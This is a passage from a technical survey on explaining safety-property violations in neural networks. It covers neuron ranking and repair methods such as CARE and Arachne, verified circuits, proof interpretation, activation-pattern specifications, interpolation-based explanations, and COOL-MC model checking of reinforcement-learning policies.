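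An engineer who had only input B would find that removing either neuron works and might choose the wrong one. Running the network twice gives a row's outputs at A and B, but filling in the last column requires a verifier. Engineers should therefore verify the whole property again after a removal fixes the counterexample. Researchers have also done this for pruned policy networks, which choose actions over many steps.

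The result also depends on which value replaces the neuron's output. Researchers who study the internal components of networks call this replacement "patching". As Hadad, Katz and Bassan note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), critics consider zero arbitrary because that value may never have occurred in training. A common alternative is the neuron's average output, which is 1/6 for both neurons if the inputs are spread evenly.

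With h2 fixed at its average of 1/6, the output at B is about 1.17, so the violation remains, whereas setting h2 to zero removed it. With h1 fixed at its average, also 1/6, both A and B satisfy the property, but the input (0, 0, 1) now violates it, with an output of about 1.33 where the original network gave exactly 1. Zero is the right choice for an engineer considering deleting the neuron, while the average is useful for testing whether the violation depends on how the neuron responds to this particular input.

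Removing neurons one at a time can also miss some that are responsible. Suppose the network had a second copy of h1 with the same weight of 2. Removing either copy alone would leave y = 2 at A, so neither would look necessary for the violation, but removing both would eliminate it.

### Ranking neurons by their effect

In a large network, an engineer needs a ranking to decide which neurons to change. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, introduced a method called CARE that ranks hidden neurons by

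E[b | do(h = β)],

where b measures the bad behaviour and do(h = β) means that CARE holds neuron h at the value β, whatever its inputs. CARE estimates this average by running the network on many sampled inputs. It then selects the top 10% of neurons and adjusts their weights by particle swarm optimisation, a search in which many candidate settings move towards the best ones found so far. The search also penalises any loss of accuracy.

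In the running example, the average output over the allowed range is 0.5. Holding h1 at 0 lowers it to about 0.17, and holding h2 at 0 lowers it to about 0.33, so h1 has the larger effect. This matches the full removal test, though the average again doesn't show that B needs h2.

For safety properties, Sun and colleagues define b using only the score of the desirable class. The violation margin would be a better measure, as it is for scoring inputs.

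The CARE paper tested its method on three ACAS Xu networks already known to violate a property. For each network, it sampled 10,000 counterexamples and measured how many the changed network handled correctly. To find out whether the ranking mattered, it repeated the search on the same number of neurons chosen by gradient or at random, and on all the weights at once.

| Network | CARE's ranking | Gradient | Random | All weights |
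|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,9 | 99.4% | 0.04% | 2.1% | 57.1% |
| N3,3 | 100% | 92.5% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| N1,9 | 99.99% | 14.5% | 6.6% | 90.7% |

The large gaps on two of the networks suggest that CARE's ranking finds neurons that matter, and locating them took less than 40 seconds per network. However, the search over all the weights had only as much time as CARE and did not converge. The paper's text also reports over 90% for the gradient method on N1,9, which contradicts its table. Sun and colleagues mention correcting a sampling bug for that network, so the text may describe results from before the fix.

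After the repair, about 65 of the 10,000 counterexamples on N2,9 still violated the property, so it was false. Even a perfect score on sampled inputs wouldn't prove that the property holds.

CARE's ranking also helped Sun and colleagues remove backdoors, hidden flaws that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. The attacks' success rate fell by 99.5% on average with CARE's ranking, compared with less than 30% with the gradient ranking, and accuracy changed by less than 1% with either. When they tried to make networks treat demographic groups more equally, CARE's main benefit was a smaller loss of accuracy. Choosing neurons by gradient improved fairness more, by 73.6% on average compared with 61.9% for CARE, but it lowered accuracy by 17.8%, while CARE lowered it by less than 2%.

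*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) presents an earlier tool, Arachne, which searches for weights instead of neurons and considers only those that lead into the output layer. Arachne scores each weight by the gradient of the training loss on the misclassified input, and by the weight times the value of the neuron it comes from, which is the same product as the last-layer relevance. It keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores, then adjusts those weights by particle swarm optimisation.

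At B, this procedure selects only the weight from h1. The two weights have equal gradients, since both neurons have the value 0.5, but the weight from h1 contributes twice as much to the output. Lowering that weight from 2 to 1 happens to make the property hold everywhere, so removing h1 is unnecessary.

Sohn and colleagues deliberately under-trained three image classifiers, then used Arachne in 30 attempts on each to correct one misclassified image while keeping 200 others correctly classified. Arachne succeeded in 20% of attempts on clothing images, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on small photographs. It never succeeded when it adjusted randomly chosen weights instead. Choosing weights by gradient alone worked in 27% of attempts on traffic signs and 20% on photographs, so adding the second score helped on both.

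Calling such weights faulty can be misleading. When Arachne changed a few weights to stop a network from calling cats dogs, this mistake became 27.5% less common in the training images and 21.3% less common in the test images, but the network began to misclassify some dogs that it had previously recognised. The weights were part of the boundary between the two classes, and moving it helped one class at the expense of the other.

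Later work kept the two stages of finding suspects and then searching for better weights. *NeuRecover* (2022) adds information from the network's training history. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), a survey, covers both CARE and CCBR, which finds faulty neurons by counterfactual tracing and adjusts them with a different search algorithm. The survey concludes that causal repair still faces several key challenges in practice.

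### Sets of neurons and verified circuits

Neurons can cancel each other, so judging them one at a time is risky. Suppose three neurons in the last hidden layer all have the value 1 at a counterexample, their output weights are 1.5, 0.9 and −0.9, and the limit is again 1. The second and third neurons cancel each other, so the output is 1.5. Removing only the second lowers the output to 0.6 and removes the violation, which makes that neuron look necessary. Removing the third as well brings the output back to 1.5, so the first neuron alone is enough to produce the violation.

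This also means that the deletion algorithm may need to test a neuron more than once, though it never needs to retest an input. In this example, the algorithm keeps the first two neurons on the first pass, because removing either would end the violation, and drops the third. On a second pass it can also drop the second neuron, since the output without it is now 1.5.

Hadad and colleagues have worked out these issues for circuits, which are parts of a network that researchers believe produce some behaviour. They distinguish four strengths of minimality:

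- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component that it can't lose.
- A locally minimal circuit can't lose any single component.
- A subset-minimal circuit can't lose any group of components either.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any circuit that works.

Repeated passes of deletion produce a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the network's size. A binary search needs only a logarithmic number of tests but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

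Most methods for finding circuits test them on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to cover a whole region instead. Their basic requirement is

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region,

where f is the full network, f_C is the circuit with everything else fixed at constant values, and δ is the permitted difference. They place a copy of the circuit beside the network, feed both the same input, and ask the verifier whether the outputs can differ by more than δ. In their experiments on vision models with α,β-CROWN, even tiny changes to the input broke the agreement for circuits that sampling had found.

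A second guarantee covers the choice of patching value by requiring the circuit to agree with the network at a given input when the removed neurons take any values they could reach on a region of other inputs. At B, if each input may move by up to 0.2, h2 ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. With h1 held at its value in B, the output then stays between 1.1 and 1.7. So h2 is necessary for the violation only if its replacement value can be as low as 0, which no input in that range produces.

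Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with the network, whether or not the network's output is acceptable. Their guarantee can still help explain a violation. If the network's output exceeds the limit by more than δ throughout a region, a circuit whose output stays within δ of the network's must also violate the property there. h2 is off for all allowed inputs within 0.1 of A, so h1 alone agrees with the network exactly. The output in this region is at least 1.6, which proves that h1 produces the violation throughout the region and not only at A.

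The deletion algorithms also work with any yes-or-no test of a circuit. To explain a violation, an engineer could replace the agreement test with one that checks whether the circuit still violates the property everywhere in the region. This test requires only a query on the circuit itself, and the resulting circuits could be smaller because they don't have to reproduce the exact output.

### What a proof shows when the property holds

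When a verifier proves that a property holds, an engineer can examine the proof. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) look for the neurons that a robustness proof relies on. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the verifier computes an interval that contains every value the neuron can take for the allowed inputs. Their tool, ProFIt, calculates the neuron's priority by multiplying the largest absolute value in this interval by the absolute value of the neuron's weight in the property.

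ProFIt then keeps the higher-priority half of the neurons, disconnects the rest, and checks whether the verifier can still prove the property. If so, it discards the disconnected half and tries to halve the remaining set. If not, it keeps the top half and searches the disconnected half for the other neurons needed for the proof. The number of checks therefore grows logarithmically with the number of neurons.

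The sets are often small. For a normally trained digit network with 100 neurons in this layer, ProFIt kept an average of about two over 459 proofs, compared with five when it ranked neurons by gradient and 20 when it ranked them at random. For a normally trained photograph network, the corresponding averages were 11, 18 and 30.

Banerjee and colleagues also mapped the most important neuron in each proof back to the image. In normally trained networks, that neuron often depended partly on background pixels, even though the robustness property held. Networks trained on adversarial images relied less on the background. Networks trained to make verification succeed ignored most of the background, but also ignored some meaningful parts of the object. The researchers made these comparisons by inspecting the images by eye.

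ProFIt can't explain a violation directly, because it stops if the verifier cannot prove the property, leaving no proof to examine. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) point out that a counterexample is its own proof, since anyone can run it through the network and see the violation. To show that a property holds, the verifier has to rule out every case. Its proof is a tree whose branches are the on and off cases of neurons, and each leaf contains a combination of linear constraints that leads to a contradiction. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), this tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

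Isac and colleagues shorten these proofs. The verifier derives many intermediate bounds on neurons, and their algorithm works back from each contradiction to find the bounds used to derive it. It also drops bounds that contribute so little that the contradiction holds without them. The best version of the algorithm reduced proof size by 37% to 82%. For the ACAS Xu networks, though, the average proof still contained about 53,000 vectors, down from 302,000, each justifying one intermediate bound or one contradiction. The proofs are meant for an independent program that checks the verifier's work, and a person could not read one of that length.

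Even a short proof can still split on a different neuron from the one that causes violations. For example, the weaker property y ≤ 2.25 holds in the running example. The relaxed bound for h1 gives y ≤ x1 + x2 + h2. If h2 is off, this is at most 2. If h2 is on, it becomes x2 + x3, which is also at most 2. The proof therefore needs to split only on h2, although h1 causes every violation of y ≤ 1. The split resolves the verifier's uncertainty about how the two neurons combine, which has little to do with which one increases the output.

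ProFIt's test would be no more helpful here. Both neurons can only raise y, so disconnecting them can never push y above an upper limit, and the proof of y ≤ 2.25 doesn't depend on either. A proof that a property holds relies on neurons that push the output towards satisfying it, not on the neurons that cause a violation by pushing it the other way.

An engineer could use these tools on a violation indirectly. When a verifier confirms that a set of inputs is sufficient, it proves that the property fails for every allowed value of the other inputs, and the engineer could examine that proof with ProFIt. At A, with x1 and x2 held at 1, the verifier must prove that y stays above 1 for every x3. Disconnecting h2 leaves the proof intact because y is still 2, but disconnecting h1 lowers y to 0 and the proof fails. This proves that x1 and x2 produce the violation through h1, whatever the value of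 x3, which explains the violation in terms of both inputs and neurons.

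## Tracing the activation path to the violation

At A, the path to the violation runs from x1 and x2 through h1 to the output. In a ReLU network, fixing the activation pattern reduces the whole network to one linear formula, which gives the exact condition for the violation.

### From a pattern to a formula

In the first hidden layer, the sum entering each ReLU neuron is a linear function of the inputs. When the activation pattern is fixed, each neuron outputs either 0 or its sum, so the sums entering the next layer are also linear in the inputs, and the same holds for every later layer, including the output. Each neuron also adds one linear condition on the inputs, because its sum must be positive if it is on and at most zero if it is off. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form a convex region with flat sides, called a linear region.

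Only two of the running example's four activation patterns, A and B, contain violations. In A, h1 is on (x1 + x2 > 1) and h2 is off (x3 ≤ x1), so y = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2, which breaks the limit when x1 + x2 > 1.5. In B, both are on (x1 + x2 > 1 and x3 > x1), so y = x1 + 2·x2 + x3 − 2, which breaks the limit when x1 + 2·x2 + x3 > 3.

The coefficients in these formulas come from the activation paths. The coefficient of input j is

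C_j = Σ_p Π_e w(e)

where p runs over the paths of active neurons from input j to the output, e runs over the connections on a path, and w(e) is the weight of a connection. At B, x1 has two paths. The one through h1 has the value 1 × 2 = 2 and the one through h2 has −1 × 1 = −1, so the coefficient is 1. Multiplying by the input values at B divides the output by route: x1 adds 1 through h1 and removes 0.5 through h2, x2 adds 2, x3 adds 1, and the bias removes 2, for a total of 1.5. Sbai hoped to get this kind of breakdown from LIME.

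### Following one path with DeepCheck

DeepCheck analyses neural networks using symbolic execution, a technique from software testing. A symbolic executor runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. At each "if" statement, it records the condition that inputs must meet to take the same branch. Together, these conditions describe the inputs that follow the same path. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrite a ReLU network as a program in which each neuron is an "if" statement, so an activation pattern becomes a path through the program. Exploring every path would be impractical, so DeepCheck follows only the path of one chosen input.

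The program keeps a list of coefficients, one per input, along with each neuron's value. It computes each neuron's list by combining the previous layer's lists with the same weights it uses for the values, and sets the list to zero if the neuron is off. At B the lists are (1, 1, 0) for h1 and (−1, 0, 1) for h2, which gives (1, 2, 1) for y. DeepCheck can then rank the inputs by coefficient, by the coefficient's absolute value, or by the coefficient times the input's value.

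Gopinath, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Symbolic Execution for Importance Analysis and Adversarial Generation in Neural Networks* that these coefficients are the partial derivatives of the output and that any gradient method could replace them. The third ranking also matches basic LRP for the inputs. DeepCheck's main addition is the path condition. The tool lets one or two pixels vary, fixes the rest, and uses a solver to search for new values that keep the activation pattern but change the predicted class.

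They tested this on a digit-recognition network with three hidden layers of 10 neurons each and 92% accuracy, using one image of each digit. Across the ten images, they found 126 pixels that could each change the prediction alone, ranging from one each in the images of "2", "3" and "6" to 47 in the image of "7". When they ranked pixels by coefficient times value, the top 39 from each image together included 59 of the 126. The search found a first such pixel within 21 attempts on every image, while a scan from the top left took up to 516. The images have black backgrounds, and black pixels have a value of zero, so this ranking puts background pixels below any pixel with a positive score.

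The results for text were less consistent. On a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, choosing words by rank rather than at random produced an attack with fewer replaced words for seven of eleven sentences and more for the other four.

To explain a violation, an engineer could reverse this search, starting from the counterexample and asking which inputs can restore the property along the same path. With x1 free at A, the solver returns x1 = 0.5, where y is exactly 1. With x1 free at B, there is no solution, because y is 1 + x1 and h1 stays on only if x1 is above 0. Yet x1 = 0 restores the property by switching h1 off. The absence of a solution therefore rules out only changes that keep the activation pattern the same, although Gopinath and colleagues describe it as a proof that changes to the freed inputs cannot alter the prediction.

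Their attacks also show that a network can give a right and a wrong answer with identical activation patterns. A list of the neurons that switched on or off would therefore be empty for these attacks, as it is for A and its closest correct inputs. The coefficients and the inequality for the violation are still informative in these cases. *NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tool from some of the same researchers that translates trained networks into Java so that an existing symbolic executor can analyse them.

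### Proving that a pattern implies an output

A full activation pattern often describes very few inputs. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for smaller patterns that still guarantee an output. Their patterns set some neurons to on, set others to off, and leave the rest free. A pattern σ implies a condition P on the output if

σ(x) ⇒ P(F(x)) for every input x,

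where F is the network.

Reluplex can check whether an activation pattern implies an output property P. It searches for an input that satisfies the negation of P and gives the summed input to each neuron in the pattern the required sign. If no such input exists, the pattern implies P. Otherwise, Reluplex returns an input that follows the pattern but violates P. When the pattern covers every neuron, all the constraints on the network are linear and the solver has no cases to split. Each neuron outside the pattern may add a split.

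Their first algorithm shrinks the pattern of a single input whose output satisfies P:

1. Record the state of every neuron.
2. Check whether this full pattern implies P. If it doesn't, return the pattern together with the linear inequality that P puts on the inputs.
3. Otherwise, free whole layers, starting from the last hidden layer, until P no longer follows.
4. Restore the layer that caused the failure, then free its neurons one by one, keeping only those that P needs.

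This takes at most n + m calls to the solver after the first check, where n is the number of layers and m is the number of neurons in the widest layer. Every layer before the restored one stays fixed, so the result is always a convex region of inputs.

Suppose P is y ≤ 1 and the input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where both neurons are off. Freeing both neurons would allow A, so the algorithm restores them. Freeing only h1 would still allow A, so h1 stays in the pattern. With h1 off, y equals h2, which is never above 1, so the algorithm removes h2 from the pattern. The remaining pattern, "h1 off", guarantees P for half of the allowed inputs.

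For the violation at A, P is y > 1. The algorithm stops at step 2 because A's pattern also includes correct inputs, such as (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), where y = 0.4. It returns the pattern with the inequality x1 + x2 > 1.5. This region is exact and contains five sevenths of all violations. It could be larger because h2 can never lower y, so inputs with x1 + x2 > 1.5 violate the property whether h2 is on or off. Dropping the condition on h2 raises the share to six sevenths.

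But dropping a condition requires a new proof. If the weight from h2 to y were −1 instead of 1, the input (0.6, 1, 1) would satisfy x1 + x2 > 1.5, yet y would be only 0.8. An engineer can read the formula for a full pattern directly from the weights, but must have a solver check every way of completing a partial pattern before relying on it.

### How many inputs a pattern covers

Gopinath and colleagues counted how many of 60,000 training images followed particular activation patterns in a digit-recognition network with ten layers of ten neurons. A pattern for "6" that fixed the first layer and one neuron in the second matched 3,904 images, while a pattern for "9" that fixed all 100 neurons matched only one.

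They also used decision trees to find patterns within a single layer. The tree learned from many inputs which combinations of on and off neurons went with each output, so the solver needed to check only the most promising candidates. If a check failed, they added more neurons to the pattern and tried again. Patterns in later layers can group inputs that look quite different. One pattern of six neurons in the seventh layer covered 5,333 images of "0". But such a pattern corresponds to a union of many convex regions, which is harder to describe in terms of the inputs.

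The difference was larger on an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A pattern in the fifth layer, associated with the advice "clear of conflict", covered about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs. Gopinath and colleagues proved a strengthened version of it within five minutes. They also proved 3,600 patterns that fixed every neuron up to that layer, at about a minute each, but together these covered only 5,532 inputs. Using the fifth-layer pattern as an intermediate step cut the time to prove one safety property from 31 minutes to seven.

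To make a pattern readable, they fit a box inside its region, with a range for each input, and use linear programming to maximise the total width of the ranges. In the experiment that comes closest to explaining a violation, they applied this to an image of a "1" that the network misclassified as a "2". The network gives every image in the box the same wrong label, so a developer can look at many related failures instead of one and use them for retraining.

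However, the box can be flat, with an input fixed at a single value. For the violations with A's pattern, the box with the greatest total width fixes x1 at 1, while x2 ranges from just above 0.5 to 1 and x3 takes any value. Many of the boxes that Gopinath and colleagues list for ACAS Xu likewise fix the intruder's heading.

A verifier's search can also supply partial activation patterns. NeuralSAT, the verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), builds a tree in which each path is one such pattern. If the search ends in a counterexample, the path to it is a candidate pattern, but other inputs that match it may satisfy the property.

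### Activation patterns as specifications

Robustness properties usually cover a small neighbourhood around each known image. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) object that unseen images of the same digit often lie outside these neighbourhoods, while misclassified images can lie much closer. They propose using activation patterns to define which inputs a property covers.

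The pattern for a class comes from running the network on the training images of that class and counting how often each neuron is on. A neuron enters the pattern as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of the images, and as "off" if it is on for at most a share 1 − δ. With δ = 1, the pattern contains only neurons that behave the same way on every image. Lowering δ adds neurons, so fewer images follow the pattern.

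Adding up their results for all ten digits gives the following totals for the 10,000 test images.

| δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

These counts are statistics, so Geng and colleagues use the verifier Marabou to check whether every input that follows a pattern receives the right class. They also check that no input can follow the patterns of two classes, and combine patterns with ordinary neighbourhoods. In their experiments, verified patterns covered up to 84% of the digit test images, compared with 0% for neighbourhoods around the training images. For small photographs, they could verify neighbourhoods with ten times the radius by also requiring inputs to follow the pattern. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*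 (2024) continues this work with a search for smaller patterns.

Given a counterexample, the engineer could list the neurons whose states differ from the intended class's pattern. If that pattern has been verified, every misclassified input must differ from it in at least one neuron. The list narrows the search, but some neurons on it may have no influence on the error, so the engineer would still need to run the tests described earlier for responsible neurons.

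A verified pattern shows that the network gives the same answer throughout a region, but not that the answer is correct. The "1" that the network misclassified as a "2" also had a pattern that led consistently to "2". Checking whether an answer is correct requires labels or a property that someone wrote independently of the network.

### Explanations as regions of the input space

The inequality x1 + x2 > 1.5 is easier to read than a list of neuron states, and it covers more violations than A's pattern. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) introduces a general method for finding such conditions. A space explanation is a formula over the inputs that guarantees a chosen class for every input that satisfies it. To explain a violation, the formula would have to guarantee that the property fails.

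*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) shows that sufficient sets of inputs and ranges of input values are special cases. The three kinds of explanation compare as follows when applied to A.

| Explanation of the violation at A | Shape of the region | Share of all violations |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | line | 0 |
| x1 > 0.75 and x2 > 0.75 | box | 3/7 |
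| x1 + x2 > 1.5 | prism | 6/7 |

The first two treat each input separately, so they can't express that a higher x1 makes up for a lower x2. (The remaining seventh of the violations, which includes B, satisfies only the other inequality, x1 + 2·x2 + x3 > 3.)

Space explanations come from Craig interpolation, a technique that extracts a more general statement from a proof of contradiction. Let formula S fix the input to A, and let formula N describe the network, the allowed inputs and the requirement y ≤ 1. S and N cannot both be true, because A violates the property. An interpolant is a formula I that follows from S, still contradicts N, and uses only the variables S and N share, which are the inputs.

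In the example, N implies x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5, because y is at least 2·(x1 + x2 − 1). S implies x1 + x2 ≥ 2, which contradicts this. One interpolation algorithm would keep the part from S and return x1 + x2 ≥ 2. Within the allowed range, this is true only if both inputs are 1. Its dual would negate the part from N and return x1 + x2 > 1.5. Both results are correct, but the second covers far more inputs. The user therefore has to choose an algorithm as well as a counterexample.

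This method needs one proof instead of one query per input. It also lets the user start from an existing explanation and widen it, or widen only some of the inputs. Finding the proof is the hard part, because the solver may have to check both states of every neuron.

### Using the activations to find these regions faster

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) shorten that search in two ways, both using the activation pattern of the input they want to explain.

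With guiding, the solver first tries the state that each neuron has at the chosen input. It can still try the other state, so guiding doesn't restrict the explanation. With fixing, the formula contains only the state at the chosen input, so the solver can't try the other. The resulting explanation alone would be correct only for a simplified network, so the method adds the fixed neurons' conditions to it. The simplified and original networks behave identically on inputs that meet these conditions, so the combined explanation is valid for the original.

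At A, fixing both neurons adds x1 + x2 > 1 and x3 ≤ x1 to the condition x1 + x2 > 1.5. Gopinath and colleagues' algorithm returns the same region.

A hybrid method fixes only the neurons that keep the same state when a small change to the input alters the predicted class. It leaves the other neurons free and uses guiding throughout. For a counterexample, the natural changed input would be a nearby one that satisfies the property.

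Kolárik and colleagues tested these methods on fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer. The networks had up to 14 hidden layers for three image datasets and up to eight for two medical ones. The researchers used 100 inputs from each dataset and limited each explanation to between 5 and 15 minutes. The earlier method, without guiding or fixing, could no longer finish within the limit once networks had about four layers. Fixing every neuron was fastest on traffic signs and the medical data, but it timed out on deeper networks for digits and small photographs. The researchers attribute these timeouts to a weakness in their solver. The hybrid was usually the best or second-best method.

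Fixing neurons should narrow an explanation, as it does at A. But on heart-attack risk networks with one to four layers, the explanations with every neuron fixed contained all the explanations from guiding alone and 98% of those from the hybrid. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises more easily from the simpler, convex constraints. These comparisons used an interpolation algorithm that stays fairly close to the chosen input, and comparisons with more general algorithms were often inconclusive.

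Their methods were much faster than VeriX on the image datasets, while VeriX was slightly faster on the heart-attack data. They could not get the newer VeriX+ to run on their full set of tests, so it is unclear which approach is faster now. Their explanations are also much larger than VeriX's, which take up a few kilobytes. They can reach hundreds of megabytes, far too much for anyone to read. A user needs another tool to turn such a formula into a picture, for example by finding how far each pixel can darken without changing the class.

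A second version of the method resembles model checking in the strict sense. It treats each layer as one step of a transition system and searches for statements about the neurons that remain true from layer to layer and guarantee the output class. Fixing the activations made this search much faster on the medical data, but the prototype timed out on every image network.

All these experiments explain classifications. To explain a violation, an engineer would replace "the network chooses a different class" in the solver's formula with "the property holds", as in the interpolation example for A. The argument that fixing is valid would still apply, since it depends only on the two networks agreeing wherever the added conditions are true.

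### Smooth activations and attention

The exact formulas require piecewise linear functions. Convolutions are linear, and max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, becomes linear once the pattern also records which value was largest. A sigmoid or softmax applied only to the final scores also causes little difficulty, because it preserves their order, so the analysis can use the scores before it.

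Unlike ReLU, smooth activation functions have no off state. Suppose h2 used softplus, ln(1 + e^z), instead of ReLU. At A its incoming sum is −0.5, so it would output about 0.47 with a slope of 0.38. x3 would affect y at every input, and no activation pattern could remove it from the formula. An engineer can still compute the slopes at the counterexample, but they are exact only at that point.

A verifier can replace a smooth curve with linear upper and lower bounds. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes how bound-based methods handle sigmoid and tanh, but these methods may fail to prove a true statement. An explanation proved with such bounds is valid but may cover fewer inputs than it could. Kolárik and colleagues say their method extends to smooth functions in this way, but they tested only ReLU networks.

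Attention layers, the central component of transformers, add another difficulty because they compute weights from the input with a softmax and multiply them by other values that also depend on the input. These products keep a transformer's output from being linear even if every ReLU neuron has a fixed state. None of the pattern-based methods above has been reported as tested on attention layers. For a violation in a transformer, sufficient sets of inputs are currently the better-tested choice, since VeriX+ has computed them for small transformers, though only to explain predictions.

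## Explaining violations by networks that act over time

The networks discussed so far take one input, produce one output and stop. A policy is a network that acts repeatedly. It takes the state of its environment as input, chooses an action, and then receives the resulting state. Most policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts the network to earn more reward.

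A car that hits a wall may have turned the wrong way ten steps earlier, so the explanation has to identify when the mistake happened as well as which inputs led to it. If the environment is partly random, even a good policy sometimes fails, so the property limits how often it may fail. One failed run is usually not enough to violate such a property.

### From a policy to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of the environment. It has a set of states, including an initial one, a set of actions, and a probability Tr(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. It also has rewards, and labels such as "failed" that mark the states a property refers to. The MDP leaves the choice of action open. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state, which turns the MDP into an induced Markov chain with the probabilities

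Tr_π(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′).

Engineers write properties of such chains in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. The query P=?(F failed) returns the probability that a run ever reaches a failed state, and the property P≤0.05(F failed) limits it to 5%. The model checker finds this probability by solving one equation per state,

p(s) = Σ_s′ Tr_π(s, s′) · p(s′),

where p is 1 at failed states and 0 at states from which failure is impossible.

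Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives a four-state model small enough to solve by hand. At the start, treatment a0 leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7. Treatment a1 leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the intermediate state, the patient survives with probability 0.8 and dies with probability 0.2. The probability of death is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 under a policy that chooses a1 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 under a policy that chooses a0.

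If the property limits the probability of death to 0.2, the policy that chooses a1 violates it because of its choice of treatment. If the limit is 0.1, every policy violates the property, and no analysis of the network can explain why. An engineer should therefore first compute the best probability that any policy can reach. In Gross's full sepsis model, for example, no policy can keep the probability of low blood pressure below 0.527.

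The counterexample may also need more than one run. Suppose the limit is 0.65 and the policy chooses a1. The run that goes straight to death has probability 0.6, and the run through the intermediate state has probability 0.08. Only their sum, 0.68, exceeds the limit, so the counterexample has to contain both. When the choice of action is still open, even a set of runs may not be enough. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows that some violations have no tree-shaped counterexample, and uses another MDP as the counterexample instead.

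The violation margin is now the failure probability minus the limit, here 0.68 − 0.65 = 0.03. It depends on every state the policy can reach, so an engineer can't compute it from one run of the network and then score the inputs as before.

### How COOL-MC works

COOL-MC, which Gross, Jansen and colleagues first published in 2022, connects a trained policy to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The user supplies the network, a PCTL query, and an MDP written in the modelling language PRISM. The analysis then has five steps:

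1. Run the network on the initial state to get its action.
2. Add every state to which this action can lead, along with its probability, and do the same for each new state. Skip states that no longer matter to the query, such as those after a failure.
3. Pass the finished chain to Storm, which computes the exact probability.
4. Apply an explanation method, such as the gradient, to the network's decisions in the states of the chain.
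5. Alter the policy, for example by removing an input or replacing an action, then build the chain again and repeat the query.

The chain includes only the states that the policy reaches, which makes it smaller than the full MDP. COOL-MC has to rebuild the chain after each alteration because the altered policy may reach different states.

Steps 4 and 5 provide different kinds of evidence. An input with a large gradient in some state may make no difference to safety, whereas altering the policy and checking it again directly measures the change in the failure probability.

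COOL-MC needs a finite set of states and actions, and a memoryless policy, which chooses its action from the current state alone. If the policy depends on earlier events, the modeller has to add those events to the state.

### A policy for maintaining three bridges

The most complete example is *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), which studies a policy that maintains three bridges for 20 years. Each bridge's condition is rated on the scale US inspectors use, from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed), and starts between 7 and 9. Every year the policy chooses one of four actions for each bridge: nothing (costing 0 units), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). The bridges share a budget of 10 units, which refills every four years.

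The network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons. Its inputs are the three conditions, the remaining budget, the year, the position in the four-year budget cycle, and a technical flag for the first step. Gross trained it on 10,000 simulated episodes. Each year's reward is 1 minus the share of the maximum cost that the policy spends, as long as no bridge has failed.

The induced chain for the failure query has 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full MDP. Storm computed a probability of 3.55% that at least one bridge fails within the 20 years. The probability that some bridge drops to condition 2 or below is 11.9%. Checking the full MDP showed that the lowest attainable probability is 0% in both cases, so all of these failures are avoidable.

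Whether 3.55% violates the property depends on the limit. The policy would meet the 5% limit that Gross gives as an example, but it would exceed a limit of 1% by 2.55 percentage points.

These figures don't apply to real bridges, because Gross made up most of the deterioration probabilities and took only those for conditions 4 to 7 from an earlier study. The results also come from one policy, trained with one random seed, so another policy trained the same way might have different faults.

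### What the scores show about bridge 1

Gross computed the gradient of the network's output with respect to each input and averaged its absolute value over the reachable states. The year and the position in the budget cycle scored highest, at 2.53 and 2.41. The condition of bridge 1 scored 2.09, compared with 1.28 for bridge 2 and 0.88 for bridge 3. The three bridge conditions use the same scale, so their scores are easier to compare with each other than with the score for the year.

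Gross then repeated the calculation for states where one bridge was at 3 or below and the other two were at 5 or above. One might expect a sensible policy to respond most to the damaged bridge.

| Damaged bridge | Input with the highest score | Score and rank of the damaged bridge's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 | condition of bridge 1 (2.74) | 2.74, first |
| Bridge 2 | condition of bridge 1 (1.43) | 1.11, third |
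| Bridge 3 | position in the budget cycle (4.03) | 1.23, sixth |

Gross concludes that the policy is biased towards bridge 1 and may neglect bridge 3. The scores support the claim that the network's output is more sensitive to bridge 1, but they don't show that this causes the failures. The averages cover all reachable states, including those on runs where no bridge fails, and give every state equal weight, however rarely the policy reaches it. Gross also describes the bridges as heterogeneous, so some difference in treatment may be justified.

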